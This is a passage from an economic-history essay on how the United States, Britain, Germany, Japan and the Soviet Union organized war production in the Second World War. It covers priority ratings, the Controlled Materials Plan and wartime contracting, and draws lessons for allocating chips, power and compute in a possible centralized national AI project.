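| Japan | 43 points (1942–44) | Strong on paper, but army and navy were rivals |
| Britain | 38 points (1939–41) | Strong |
| United States | 31–32 points (1941–43) | Weak at first, stronger from 1942 |
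| Germany | 29 points (1939–41) | Weak, with several competing agencies |

The Soviet Union shifted to war production fastest, while its administration was in chaos. Japan shifted almost as fast, but too late. Harrison thinks detailed controls mattered less than whether an economy could keep functioning under attack, with food reaching the cities and fuel reaching the factories.

He attributes the Allied victory mostly to economic size. The Allied great powers together produced about twice as much as the Axis powers in 1941 and 3.3 times as much in 1944. Italy's economy was so small that it hardly mattered how thoroughly the country mobilized. On the eastern front, the German and Soviet economies were close in size, so the share that each could put into the war was critical. If American and Chinese AI developers are also closely matched, how each country organizes them could matter more than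 organization did for the United States in 1944.

In the 2004 paper, Harrison used twenty national records from the two world wars to measure the role of development. He found that prewar income per head, together with which war it was, accounted for about three fifths of the variation in how total output changed. Rich countries had productive farms that could spare workers, and officials who could count, tax and ration. But many of the richest countries were also far from the fighting. When he included distance, income no longer had a clear effect of its own, so geography may explain some of the three fifths.

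He also compared how quickly fourteen governments shifted spending to the war in their first full year of fighting. Income, distance and the type of economic system together explained more than four fifths of the variation. A command economy, in which the state directs production by order, appeared to add about 32 percentage points to the shift. Income and distance alone explained about 43 percent of the variation.

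The only command economy in the data is the wartime Soviet Union, so this is weaker evidence for central control than it looks. The 32 points include the effects of everything else that was unusual about that country in 1942, such as a German invasion that threatened its survival. A fast rise in spending also does not prove that a government spent the money well.

Harrison's results suggest that a country's existing wealth mattered more than its organization. For AI, the equivalent of that wealth would be the chips, power plants and engineers a country has before any central project begins. But Harrison warns against applying the pattern outside 1914 to 1945, because a small rich country or a large poor one can now buy nuclear weapons for a few billion dollars. Stealing model weights could be an even cheaper way to catch up.

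### Soviet evacuation and Japanese duplication

Two days after Germany invaded in June 1941, the Soviet leadership set up a council to move factories out of the German army's path. Between July and November, more than 1,500 enterprises went east by rail, many of them arms plants. Harrison (1988) considers the evacuation the Kremlin's first clear-sighted response to the economic emergency and credits it with saving the specialized defense industry.

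The evacuation suited central control unusually well. Any factory that did not leave within weeks might be lost, and officials knew exactly what they wanted to save. Everyone needed the same railways, which were also carrying troops to the front. Factories could not have outbid the army for trains, and nobody would have wanted them to. Local people did much of the work without Moscow's permission, so the central government helped mainly by providing trains and destinations.

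Longer-term preparation helped too. Before the war the Soviet government had placed defense orders throughout civilian industry, so many factories could convert quickly to war production. It had also forced peasants onto collective farms, which Harrison calls a disaster for peacetime development. In the First World War, Russian peasants had fed themselves first and left the cities short. In the Second, collective farming let the state take food for soldiers and war workers and leave the peasants what remained. Control of this one essential input may explain more of Soviet resilience than planning does.

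Japan had the opposite problem, because its army and navy ran separate aircraft programs and competed for the same metals and engineers. They bought separate licences for the same German aircraft engine and had different companies build it. Each sponsored its own atomic bomb research, and from 1943 the army built its own transport submarines. Some of this resembles the duplication in Bolton and Farrell's model, where two organizations each build something that one could have built for both.

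Japan's army and navy both spent public money and neither could go bankrupt, so their rivalry produced the waste of competition with little of the pressure to cut costs. In November 1943 the government created a Ministry of Munitions, largely to bring aircraft production under one office. Harrison blames the failure of Japan's mobilization mostly on the loss of imports, so an earlier merger would have saved scarce materials but probably wouldn't have rescued the economy. For AI, the Japanese case is a warning about leaving two government departments to run rival national projects. It is much less relevant to competition between companies that have to attract investors and customers.

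### A checklist for AI

The theories and the wartime cases suggest four questions to ask about any activity that a government is thinking of centralizing:

- Urgency: would a delay cost more than choosing a somewhat worse supplier or method?
- Known product: can officials describe what they want and recognize it when it arrives?
- Shared bottleneck: does everyone need the same scarce input, and would a shortage stop the rest of the work?
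- Dispersed knowledge: do good decisions depend on changing facts that only the people doing the work know?

A yes to any of the first three favours central control, and a yes to the last counts against it.

The second question comes from Rockoff's finding that, apart from the Manhattan Project, the large American wartime projects he studied all used known technologies. Workers laid the first pipe of the Big Inch oil pipeline in August 1942, and oil was flowing by the following February. American magnesium output grew 72-fold. Rockoff warns that these projects are poor evidence for how quickly a government could develop something new.

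| Question | Chips and power | Training runs | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | High, since shortages delay everything else | High if a lead of months matters | High if a lead of months matters |
| Known product | Yes | Partly | No |
| Shared bottleneck | Yes | Yes, mainly chips | Chips and skilled people |
| Dispersed knowledge | Some | A good deal | A great deal |

The case for central control is strongest for chips and power. Officials can specify a transformer or a chip, and a missing transformer can leave a whole data center idle, much as missing bearings can stop a tank line. Weitzman's argument therefore supports fixing quantities for equipment that has to arrive together. A price may work better for the computing power that companies rent to run finished models, because many customers can use a little less or wait until demand falls.

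For chips, the harder question is who gets them. New chip factories take years to build, so in the short run neither a higher price nor a government order will produce many more chips. In a market, chips would go to the companies that expect to earn the most from them. That is reasonable if the government mainly wants economic growth, but less so if it has an urgent military use in mind or wants safety research that no customer will pay for. In those cases, officials would need to ration some chips and check companies' claims about their needs.

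The case for centralizing training runs is more mixed. Each developer already directs its own runs centrally, so the choice is whether a government should replace several companies' runs with one. If the companies were all training nearly identical models, merging their runs could free a lot of computing power. But officials don't know which company will train the best model, and picking the wrong one could be very expensive. They can specify how much computing power to use and which tests a model must pass, but neither they nor the developers can predict everything the model will be able to do.

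If a government instead wants to centralize training to prevent a dangerous model, faster production is the wrong goal, but Weitzman's method still applies with safety as the good that society wants. He gave the example of a river that becomes unfit for swimming at a certain level of pollution. If the danger from AI also rises sharply beyond some amount of training, a firm limit is better than a tax on computing power. If the danger rises gradually, a tax might achieve the same safety at lower cost. Nobody knows where a sharp threshold would be, so a firm limit would need a wide margin for error.

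The case for central control is weakest in AI research, because nobody can place an order for an idea that does not exist yet. Hayek's concession about experts strengthens that case only a little. A committee can read the published science, but it would miss what researchers learn from failed experiments they never write up, and it would struggle to keep up with plans that change from week to week.

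Prices do not spread this kind of knowledge either. Competing labs keep their failures secret, so several of them may spend millions of dollars on the same dead end. A merged project could let all the researchers see those results, which is probably the best argument for centralizing research. A government could get some of this benefit by paying labs to share the results of failed experiments while still letting each lab choose which experiments to run.

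## Setting feasible targets and sharing out scarce inputs

Chips and power equipment are the inputs to AI that most resemble what the War Production Board managed. Before the board could divide up steel and copper sensibly, it had to work out how much the country could build. For most of 1942, the military's plans went well beyond that.

### The feasibility dispute

Besides aircraft, Roosevelt's goals for 1942 included 45,000 tanks, 20,000 antiaircraft guns and 8 million tons of shipping, according to *Defensive War*, part of an official history of the wartime government. Hanson Baldwin, the military expert of the New York Times, thought meeting these goals would take "an industrial miracle".

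In February Nelson set up a Planning Committee to look for problems about six months ahead. Robert Nathan, a 33-year-old economist, chaired it. Simon Kuznets, who had prepared the first official estimates of American national income in the 1930s, led its research staff. Time's *Nelson's Brain Boys* called Nathan an "all-out expansionist" who had helped get an earlier and very large munitions program adopted.

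The committee checked the military's plans against national income, the total value of what the country produced in a year. Officials could tell whether the orders were feasible if they knew roughly how large that total would be and how much of it could move to war work in the time available. The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) give the estimates from the committee's first meeting. The last row is the total minus war spending.

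| | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected national income | $105–110 billion | about $125 billion |
| Munitions and war construction the country could produce | $40 billion | $60 billion |
| Military pay and subsistence | $7 billion | $10 billion |
| Left for everything else | $58–63 billion | about $55 billion |

In December 1941 the plans for 1942 passed this test. The government had scheduled $27 billion of munitions, and equipping an army of 3.6 million men would have added $8 billion. But by February, new orders for ships, Lend-Lease supplies and factories had raised the total to $47 billion. Nelson knew this was more than the committee thought possible but decided to try for it anyway.

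The orders kept growing. In September, Kuznets estimated that the country would produce at most $45–47 billion of the $55 billion now planned for 1942. He thought $75–80 billion was possible for 1943 on rather optimistic assumptions, but the goals for that year, including the shortfall carried over from 1942, came to about $97 billion.

General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply organization, was furious about the September report, according to HistoryNet. He had already tried to put the WPB under the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as Gropman recounts, and he resisted giving up materials even for spare parts for coal-mining machinery. Thomas Blaisdell, a member of the Planning Committee, thought the armed services sincerely believed that if they could buy what they wanted, the rest of the economy would take care of itself.

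Somervell's side had some good arguments. The committee admitted in its report that a very large program encouraged an all-out effort and put pressure on civilian production. Its estimates were also sometimes wrong. *Full Tide of War*, another part of the official history, puts production in 1942 at about 10 percent above the $40 billion that the experts had considered the maximum. Nelson also doubted that the country could supply armed forces of 10.8 million, but it eventually supplied over a million more.

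But a 10 percent error in the estimates would not have made the plans feasible, because they were at least 25 percent too large. On October 19 Nelson told the Joint Chiefs that the country could produce about $75 billion of munitions and war construction in 1943, while the military wanted $92 billion, or $97 billion with the backlog. He asked them which deliveries could wait until 1944. Aircraft, merchant ships, escort vessels and supplies for the Soviet Union would stay on the 1943 schedule. In November the chiefs cut the 1943 program from $92 billion to about $80 billion, a reduction of roughly an eighth.

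The Army had been revising its own plans all year. Its supply program for 1942 started at $62 billion in February and had fallen to $31 billion by November, about what the Army actually received. *Full Tide of War* gives a total of $115 billion for the 1943 program, much more than the figures in the minutes, most likely because nobody had agreed on what to count. The Planning Committee complained that the "program" was only a set of claims from separate agencies, and that parts of it, such as the Navy's, had no recognized goals.

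*The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) treats the outcome of the dispute as one of the key decisions behind the military's eventual size. The committee had wanted a more permanent body, a supreme council that would weigh military strategy, production and politics together and have authority over the separate agencies. Roosevelt did not create an office with comparable authority until the following May.

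### Why impossible targets reduce output

Setting too high a target can reduce output. Suppose a country has enough steel for 75 ships and its shipyards start 97. If every ship gets an equal share, each receives about 77 percent of the steel it needs, and the country has 97 unfinished hulls.

The American economy was never that badly coordinated, but by the summer of 1942 it had many smaller versions of the same problem. The government helped build new factories that had no prospect of getting raw materials. Some locomotive works switched to making tanks when the war effort needed locomotives more. At certain shipyards, inspectors found steel that nobody could use for eighteen months, while the Navy urgently needed steel for anti-submarine escort ships. Scores and perhaps hundreds of production lines shut down briefly because they had run out of materials.

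Kuznets's staff found that in these failures, factories were typically well ahead of schedule on easy items and well behind on difficult ones, even when a usable weapon needed both. A manufacturer of an easy part had good reason to keep making it, since he had a contract and could get the metal. The metal he used was then unavailable to manufacturers struggling with the difficult parts.

Kuznets wrote that a target somewhat above what was possible would do no damage, and might even help, if officials could keep all the parts of the program in balance. But that required detailed schedules and clear priorities, and the government had neither. An oversized program also committed every resource in advance and left no reserve for emergencies.

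Annual totals hid some of these problems. A plant with enough copper for the year might still run out in March, and a surplus in October would not make up for the weeks of lost production. Blaisdell therefore wanted goals set as rates of production, and Nathan wanted monthly schedules for every plant in the war program.

### How priority ratings lost their meaning

Until 1942 the government shared out materials mainly through priority ratings. An official rated each contract from A-1 down to A-10, then B and C. This worked reasonably well while war orders were a small part of the economy, because a tank factory could get materials before a toaster factory.

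The rating system worked less well once most of the orders were for weapons. Officials might be blamed if a contract they had rated low was late, but nobody would blame them for rating one too high. Contractors could also pass ratings on to their own suppliers, and tended to choose A-1, the top rating, for those orders too. As more orders were rated A-1, the rating became less useful for deciding which to fill first. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes the A-1 rating as having become merely a "hunting license" for materials.

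The government responded by creating higher ratings. In November 1941 it divided A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and it later added others, up to AAA. Each new top rating lost its value as the previous one had, a problem known as priority inflation. This happened because officials could issue as many high ratings as they liked, however little metal there was, and adding grades did not change that.

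Ratings also did not show how soon an order was needed. If two orders for electrical equipment had the same rating, the manufacturer filled the older one first. The Navy could therefore receive equipment for a ship it would not launch for another year while the Army waited for something it needed immediately.

### The Production Requirements Plan

The WPB's next system, the Production Requirements Plan, rationed materials factory by factory. A manufacturer reported its orders, its stocks and the materials it wanted for the next quarter, and the board decided how much it could buy. Participation was voluntary at first, from late 1941, but by October 1942 about 10,000 of the larger war contractors had to take part.

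The plan let officials compare total demand with total supply, refuse metal for obviously unnecessary products and give a factory balanced amounts of different materials. The reports also uncovered large excess stocks.

Its main weakness was that the forms contained no production schedules. An official could see that a factory wanted 500 tons of steel but not which weapons the steel was for or when the military needed them. Officials could check a request only against how much the factory had used two quarters earlier. This favored companies that were ahead of schedule, although they were often the ones that should have slowed down. Manufacturers expected the board to cut their requests, so they asked for more than they needed.

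The board also could not process the paperwork in time. In September 1942 Nathan reported that officials were still working through some forms for the quarter about to end, and would not finish the next quarter's forms until a month into that quarter. Landon-Lane and Rockoff cite earlier historians who blamed opposition inside the WPB and a staff that was too small and had too little time to organize.

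Part of that opposition came from a struggle over who would control materials. The armed services preferred a "warrant" system that would guarantee them first claim on everything. Blaisdell thought both sides had lost sight of the purpose. "We have wanted to prevent someone else from controlling," he wrote when he agreed, somewhat reluctantly, to replace the plan.

### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

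In September 1942 Nelson brought in Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had been running the Army-Navy Munitions Board, to manage the flow of materials. Eberstadt shut the rival groups in a room with British advisers who had flown over to explain how Britain allocated steel. The result was the Controlled Materials Plan, which Nelson announced on November 2. It took partial effect in April 1943 and became compulsory in July.

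The plan covered steel, copper and aluminum, on the theory that whoever controlled those three metals would control nearly everything made from them. For each quarter it worked as follows:

1. Manufacturers drew up bills of materials, which listed how much of each metal went into one tank, ship or engine. Subcontractors sent theirs to the main contractors, who sent combined figures to the government.
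2. Seven "claimant agencies", later twelve, added up what their programs needed. They included the War Department, the Navy, the Maritime Commission, the office in charge of Lend-Lease and an office that represented civilians.
3. The WPB estimated how much metal the mills could supply, and its Requirements Committee divided that supply among the claimants.
4. Each claimant cut its programs to fit its allotment and shared the metal among its main contractors.
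5. The contractors kept what they needed and passed the rest to their subcontractors, who did the same with their own suppliers.
6. Each order to a mill carried an allotment number, in effect a ration ticket, that identified the program and the month. The mill filled the order and reported the shipment to the WPB.

Anyone who cheated risked a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The WPB gave allotments directly to makers of common products, such as hardware, that sold to many kinds of customers.

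To see what this achieved, suppose the mills can supply 1,000 tons of steel and 90 tons of copper in one quarter, but three claimants want more than that.

| Claimant | Steel requested | Steel allotted | Copper requested | Copper allotted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 600 | 450 | 50 | 40 |
| Navy | 500 | 400 | 50 | 35 |
| Civilian supply | 200 | 150 | 20 | 15 |
| Total | 1,300 | 1,000 | 120 | 90 |

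The Navy wanted ten escort ships, each needing 50 tons of steel and 5 tons of copper. It now has steel for eight but copper for only seven, so it plans seven. It can use the leftover 50 tons of steel for something that needs no copper, or give it back.

The Navy orders four of the ships from one shipyard and passes on 200 tons of steel. The yard keeps 140 tons for the hulls and gives 40 to an engine builder and 20 to a pump maker. The engine builder keeps 30 tons and passes 10 to a valve maker. Each company therefore has exactly enough steel for its part of the four ships. Under priority ratings, the Navy might have started all ten ships and discovered the copper shortage later.

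In practice, claimants asked for 19.6 million short tons of ordinary carbon steel for the last quarter of 1943, when the WPB expected a supply of 15.4 million. The board allotted 16.7 million tons, about 85 percent of the requests. This was more than the expected supply, apparently to keep the mills under pressure. Officials also had to treat different shapes and alloys separately, using 13 categories for carbon steel and 21 for aluminum.

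The Controlled Materials Plan was less centralized than the system it replaced, though it is often described as the high point of American central planning. The WPB controlled only three metals and stopped deciding how much each factory should get. The military knew more than the board about which weapons were urgent, and contractors knew more about their suppliers, so the plan left those choices to them. That delegation is consistent with Hayek's argument that decisions should be left to people with local knowledge.

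### The shortage of components

The plan did little for finished parts such as valves, bearings, pumps and electric motors. A shipyard could have all the steel it needed and still be waiting for valves. Makers of these parts continued to fill orders by priority rating, with the same problems as before.

In early 1943 the Navy's escort ships, the Army's aviation fuel plants and the new synthetic rubber factories all needed many of the same parts. William Jeffers, the railroad president in charge of rubber, had to settle for 43.6 percent of what he wanted, according to Time's *Business Struggle for Power*. Each program was important enough to justify a top priority rating, so ratings could not determine which program got the parts first.

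Charles Wilson, the president of General Electric, had joined the WPB at the same time as Eberstadt to take charge of production schedules. From February 1943 the board required makers of the scarcest components to submit their delivery schedules for approval. It could then freeze a schedule so that no official could push another order in front, and it could move work from an overloaded factory to one with spare capacity. In June it also began to trace parts through the whole supply chain for some programs, including ships and tanks, but it gave up most of this in February 1944 because of the paperwork.

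### How much the plan contributed

For decades most historians gave the Controlled Materials Plan much of the credit for American war production. The writer Eliot Janeway claimed in 1951 that it had "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower". He pointed out that munitions output rose from a little over $30 billion in 1942, before the plan, to nearly $60 billion in 1943.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff looked at monthly figures instead and reached a very different conclusion. Munitions output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory in July 1943. Using statistical tests for changes in trend, they found that output of most kinds of munitions sped up around January 1942 and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944. Ammunition output sped up again in February 1943, two months before even the voluntary stage of the plan began.

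They also found that the metals were no longer very scarce by then. Copper production peaked in June 1943 and aluminum in October, and output later fell because orders fell. Contractors did not use all of their allotments, and in the last quarter of 1943 the claimants passed on allotments for only 88 percent of the expected aluminum supply.

The plan could still have helped factories get more out of the same metal and labor. At the Maritime Commission's shipyards, output per hour of work rose about 12 percent between July 1943 and its peak later that year. Landon-Lane and Rockoff treat this gain as the most the plan could have added, but think it came mainly from building long runs of the same ship. In the aircraft program, the office that distributed aluminum overstated its needs for the first two quarters. By the time its reported needs matched actual production, aircraft output was two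 months from its peak.

When they allowed for the number of unemployed workers still available, they estimated that the plan had a positive effect on every category of munitions except aircraft, but too imprecisely to rule out no effect. They suggest that the mobilization was more like a gold rush, in which firms and workers chased the high profits and wages the government was offering.

This evidence largely refutes Janeway's claim. It is weaker evidence against central control in general, because the Joint Chiefs had already cut the 1943 program in November 1942 and the WPB had begun scheduling components the following February. Metal may have been plentiful by the summer partly because those cuts had removed the most unrealistic demands. The government had also paid for much of the new capacity. Rockoff reports that steel production peaked at 1.8 times its 1939 level and that aluminum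 production rose 6.9 times.

Nathan himself had told the Planning Committee in October 1942 that the new plan would have little effect on 1943 production, since metal allotted in the spring would take months to become finished weapons. A better system in 1941 might have mattered much more, but it would have needed accurate bills of materials and trained staff that the government did not yet have.

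### Britain's manpower budget

By the middle of the war, people were Britain's scarcest resource, and from late 1942 the War Cabinet allocated them through a manpower budget. The Ministry of Labour estimated how many men and women would be available, the armed forces and the supply ministries stated how many they wanted, and ministers cut the claims until the total matched the estimate. In the same decision, ministers checked whether the whole war program was feasible, because a ministry that received fewer workers had to plan for fewer weapons.

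The United States never had an equivalent. In November 1942 Nathan calculated that if 7.5 million Americans were in uniform by the end of 1943, industry would need 4 million people beyond the normal labor force. Two of his colleagues argued for keeping the Army smaller and sending more weapons to allies instead. But the WPB did not control the size of the Army, and the separate War Manpower Commission had no power to assign civilians to jobs.

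### Testing a target for AI

National income would be a poor test of an AI project, because even a program the size of Apollo would take only a tiny share of it. A project could easily be affordable and still impossible to build on time, because a data center needs several things at once:

- **Chips.** The supply of processors depends mostly on TSMC's existing factories.
- **High-bandwidth memory.** These are stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Without them, the processor would spend most of its time waiting. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all of them.
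- **Electricity.** A large site needs generation, transformers and a connection to the grid.
- **Construction.** Builders need land, permits, cooling equipment and a great many electricians.

The scarcest of these sets the limit. Suppose a project could get processors for 5 gigawatts of data centers, memory for 4, buildings for 3.5 and electricity for 3. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.) It could run only 3 gigawatts. If its director ordered processors for 5 anyway, two fifths of them would sit idle while newer models made them obsolete. They would be like the steel in those shipyards, especially if another company had the electricity to run them.

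A high target is more useful over a longer period. Memory makers might build new factories if a government promised to buy the output, much as Roosevelt's aircraft goals encouraged manufacturers to expand. A project could therefore reasonably set a target above current capacity for three years ahead, but not for the next quarter. It would also need a committee like Nathan's, with access to suppliers' real schedules and no responsibility for meeting the target, because people who have promised a result are not the best judges of whether it is possible.

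Kuznets could calculate the steel, labor and money needed to meet a goal of 45,000 tanks, but nobody knows what inputs superintelligence requires. Officials can check whether a project will have a certain amount of computing power by 2028, but not whether that amount will be enough to build superintelligence.

### Sharing out compute

The US-China Commission's proposal to give AI supplies a "DX" rating would put them ahead of almost everything else. This could help if AI data centers were competing with ordinary office buildings for transformers, but it would not help officials choose between two AI companies that both had the rating. If officials extended it to every lab, cloud provider and power company that could claim a connection with AI, they would soon repeat the experience of 1941, when so many orders had top ratings that the ratings no longer settled which to fill first.

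Rationing compute by past use would bring back a problem of the Production Requirements Plan. The companies that already had the most chips would get the most new ones, whether or not they used them well. Companies' own requests would be no more reliable. Officials would have one advantage over the WPB, because data center operators can automatically record how busy their chips are. But chips can be busy with unimportant work, and a company could keep them running just to protect its share.

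A system closer to the Controlled Materials Plan would give blocks of computing time to a few claimants, such as the military, agencies that test models for safety, scientific researchers and commercial labs. Each would divide its block among its own projects. Officials would need to know how much computing time was available and which broad purposes mattered most, but they would not have to judge every experiment.

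Compute is easier to ration than steel in one respect, because chips can be reassigned when a job finishes, while steel built into a ship is gone. Officials could therefore correct a bad allotment of chips fairly quickly. But compute is harder to divide, because a large training run needs many thousands of connected chips for months. If five labs each receive a fifth of the chips required, they may not be able to do the run. Pooling their chips could allow the run to happen sooner, but it would mean choosing one lab's design over the others.

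Officials would also have to decide how much to control. The WPB could steer much of the economy by controlling three metals, and processors, memory and large power transformers might play a similar role in AI. But the board then faced a shortage of valves. An AI project might likewise secure its chips and then have to wait for cooling equipment or electricians.

Allocation systems also take time to set up. The Controlled Materials Plan took eight months from announcement to full operation, even after three years of experience with weaker controls. A compute plan that took as long could begin just as the shortage it was meant to fix was ending and another was starting.

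### What the Defense Production Act permits

The closest modern equivalent of the WPB's powers is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War. Three groups of powers in it would matter to an AI project:

- **Priorities and allocations.** The president can require companies to accept defense orders and fill them ahead of others. The current system has two ratings, DO and the higher DX. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities.
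- **Money for new capacity.** The government can make loans, guarantee them, or promise to buy a product so that companies will invest in producing it.
- **Information and cooperation.** Officials can demand information from companies about their production. The government can also approve voluntary agreements between competitors and give them a defense against antitrust lawsuits.

The power to demand information may be the most useful of these at first, since Nathan's committee spent months trying to find out what factories were making. President Biden used this power in 2023 to order developers to report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked that requirement in January 2025.

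The Act would not authorize everything the WPB did. Its original powers to requisition property and to control wages and prices ended in 1953. The president can use the Act to control how a material is distributed in the civilian market only if he finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without seriously disrupting that market. Chips and memory might well pass this test, but a company that lost its supply could challenge the finding in court.

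American law also has limited reach over the most important suppliers. The government could direct Micron or an American chip designer, but it could not require TSMC's factories in Taiwan or SK Hynix's in South Korea to put American orders first. It would have more control over transformers and generators made in American factories.

Presidents have interpreted the Act broadly. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that the Act has become a general-purpose tool for subsidizing favored industries under "an ever-expanding definition of national defense". That breadth would make the Act easier to apply to AI, but it would also let a president more easily direct chips to a friendly company and call this a defense need.

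Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. Congress has done so dozens of times since 1950, but it has also let them lapse, as in October 1990, less than three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait. A central AI project would need its inputs for years, so relying on the Act without a longer-term law for the project would be risky.

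## Choosing who owns and runs the work

Under the Controlled Materials Plan, officials decided how much steel went into escort ships. They also had to decide who would own the shipyards and factories, who would manage them, and how to pay the managers. The American government tried almost every arrangement, from tax relief for private owners to shipyards it staffed itself.

### Who paid for the war plants

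In 1940 most officials expected companies to build war plants with private money. Jesse Jones, who ran the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, the government's main lending agency, predicted that private sources would finance most of the permanent expansion. *The Public Role in Economic Transformation* (Bossie and Mason, 2020) traces how the government ended up owning most of the new plants instead.

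The mildest measure was the five-year tax write-off. A company could deduct 20 percent of a plant's cost from its taxable income each year, instead of the usual 5 percent for buildings and 10 percent for equipment. This suited a steelmaker that expected to keep using the plant in peacetime, and it let the company's own engineers choose what to build. Companies claimed the write-off on $6.5 billion of facilities. Bossie and Mason suspect that the companies would have built many of these anyway, because they chose the safest projects.

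The write-off did little for a company that feared its orders would suddenly stop. Under the Emergency Plant Facilities program, the military promised to repay the company for a new plant in 60 monthly installments and then take ownership. But the company had to borrow the money first, and the military's payments began only once the plant was finished, so banks still considered the loans risky. The government would have ended up paying the full cost without removing the risk that deterred companies.

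The Defense Plant Corporation, which the Reconstruction Finance Corporation set up in August 1940, was the program that worked. An early deal with Wright Aeronautical shows the reasoning behind it. Wright had a contract for 12,000 aircraft engines but no plant to build them in. Officials first offered a loan that Wright would repay out of the price of each engine. If the orders stopped, Wright would be left with a ruinous debt, and if they continued, it would own a factory that the government had in effect paid for. So the Defense Plant Corporation kept ownership of the plant and leased it to Wright for a dollar a year.

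Government-owned, contractor-operated plants of this kind became the main form of wartime investment. By 1945 the corporation had spent $7.8 billion, including about $3 billion on aircraft plants, and owned roughly a third of the plant and equipment built during the war. According to American Affairs, its investments accounted for 96 percent of the country's synthetic rubber production, 90 percent of its magnesium and 71 percent of its aircraft and aircraft engines.

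The corporation could also reduce firms' risk without owning anything for long. Machine tool makers were mostly small firms that remembered the cancelled orders of 1918. The corporation paid them 30 percent in advance and promised to buy any tools they couldn't sell. It had to store only $23 million worth of tools out of nearly $2 billion in orders, and it later sold most of those.

The armed services also ran some production themselves. The Navy greatly expanded its own shipyards, where it already employed people who knew how to build warships. Public yards made sense for products with no civilian market, and their costs gave officials some idea of what a private yard ought to charge. But the services did not have nearly enough managers to run a whole aircraft industry.

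The federal government supplied about $20 billion of the new investment in war industries, more than two thirds of the total. It paid the full cost of 22 of the 25 largest plants. Its share was smallest in established industries such as steel and close to 100 percent in new ones such as synthetic rubber and uranium enrichment, where nobody could predict peacetime demand.

Companies' unwillingness to convert their existing factories also increased the public share. *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026) reports that early estimates of how much car-making capacity could switch to war work ranged from 15 to 50 percent, with the industry's estimates near the bottom. By October 1941 the car companies planned to do 62 percent of their defense work in new plants that the government paid for. A Senate committee noted that the companies became more optimistic about converting their old factories only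 after the government had stopped them from making cars. Officials had little choice but to rely on the industry's figures, since nobody else knew the factories as well.

### How contracts affected effort

The contractor's effort depended partly on how the government paid for the output, whoever owned the plant. Suppose officials expect an engine to cost $10,000 to make. The table shows the manufacturer's profit on each engine under four contracts.

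| Contract | Engine costs $8,000 | Engine costs $10,000 | Engine costs $12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost plus 5 percent | $400 | $500 | $600 |
| Cost plus a fixed fee of $500 | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Fixed price of $10,500 | $2,500 | $500 | loss of $1,500 |
| Fixed price of $10,500, profit capped at 10 percent of the price | $1,050 | $500 | loss of $1,500 |

A percentage contract rewards waste, and Congress banned it for American war work. A fixed fee removes the reward for waste but gives the manufacturer no reason to save. A fixed price gives a strong reason to save, provided someone can predict the cost. A cap limits profiteering, but in this example the manufacturer gains nothing by cutting the cost below $9,450.

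American officials often used cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts because they could not predict costs. Ford had to make 372 changes to the B-24 bomber's initial design, which took 48,000 hours of engineering and 290,000 hours of retooling. Under a fixed-price contract, Ford would have had to argue over who paid for each change or add a large margin to its price in advance. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, it could make each change and bill the government for the cost. Wanek acknowledges that critics blamed these contracts for waste but thinks they let manufacturers adapt faster.

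German builders responded to uncertainty in much the same way. *Negotiating contract types and contract clauses in the German construction industry* (Streb 2009) finds that early in the war, builders persuaded officials either to use cost-plus contracts or to add a risk premium to fixed prices. Later in the war, officials reopened contracts to reduce the builders' extraordinary profits.

The United States made renegotiation compulsory in 1942 for contracts that turned out unexpectedly profitable. This let officials agree on a rough price quickly and correct it later, and it probably helped keep public support for paying companies so well. But a manufacturer who expects to lose the gains from efficiency has less reason to pursue them.

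### The German aircraft contracts

Germany combined fixed prices with a system in which rival companies built one firm's design. From 1938 the aviation ministry ordered several of Junkers' competitors to assemble the Ju 88 bomber, which Junkers had designed, or to make wings, fuselages and other parts for it. Junkers gave them technical help and directed the flow of materials and labour to them, almost like a government agency. The other companies resisted sharply at first because a competitor now had a say in how they ran their factories. Together the companies built about 14,000 of the bombers.

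*Demystifying the German “armament miracle” during World War II* (Budraß, Scherner and Streb, 2005) uses this program to test a popular explanation for the rise in German weapons output after 1941. According to that explanation, Albert Speer became armaments minister in February 1942 and replaced cost-plus contracts with fixed prices that May, which gave companies a reason to become efficient. The paper draws on the annual audits and company files of seven firms that made up about half of the German aircraft industry.

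They found that the aviation ministry had already switched to fixed prices in the spring of 1937. Officials set a price when they placed an order, based on past costs and expected improvements. The manufacturer could keep what it saved as long as its profit stayed below a limit, originally 10 percent of sales. Output per production worker, measured by value added, grew fastest well before Speer took over:

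| Year | Growth in value added per production worker |
|---|---|
| 1938 | 17.3% |
| 1939 | 17.3% |
| 1940 | 9.2% |
| 1941 | 6.0% |
| 1942 | 3.5% |
| 1943 | 3.7% |

The audits also suggest how manufacturers responded to the contracts. At Junkers each price lasted for six batches of aircraft, and profits rose as costs fell, then dropped when officials set a new price. Budraß and colleagues think Junkers may have held back some improvements until after a price cut. At Siebel, officials seem to have assumed that workers making wing sets had little left to learn, and the company then cut its labour costs by about 25 percent more. Prototypes and repairs stayed on cost-plus contracts, so a company could have increased its profits by charging factory overheads to those contracts, although the auditors recorded no clear case of this.

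This is good evidence against crediting Speer with the gains, at least in aircraft. It is weaker evidence that fixed prices caused them, because the study has no comparison group of companies that stayed on cost-plus contracts, and the long production runs of the Ju 88 began soon after the contracts changed. The published version of the study, *Fixed‐price contracts, learning, and outsourcing* (Budrass, Scherner and Streb, 2009), names learning on the job and outsourcing as the main causes of productivity growth.

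Some of the fall in costs came from forced labour. Junkers's labour cost per bomber fell by 60 percent in two years, partly because it paid foreign workers and prisoners less than Germans. At Heinkel's Oranienburg works, concentration camp prisoners made up 53 percent of production workers by March 1944.

### Business or the state

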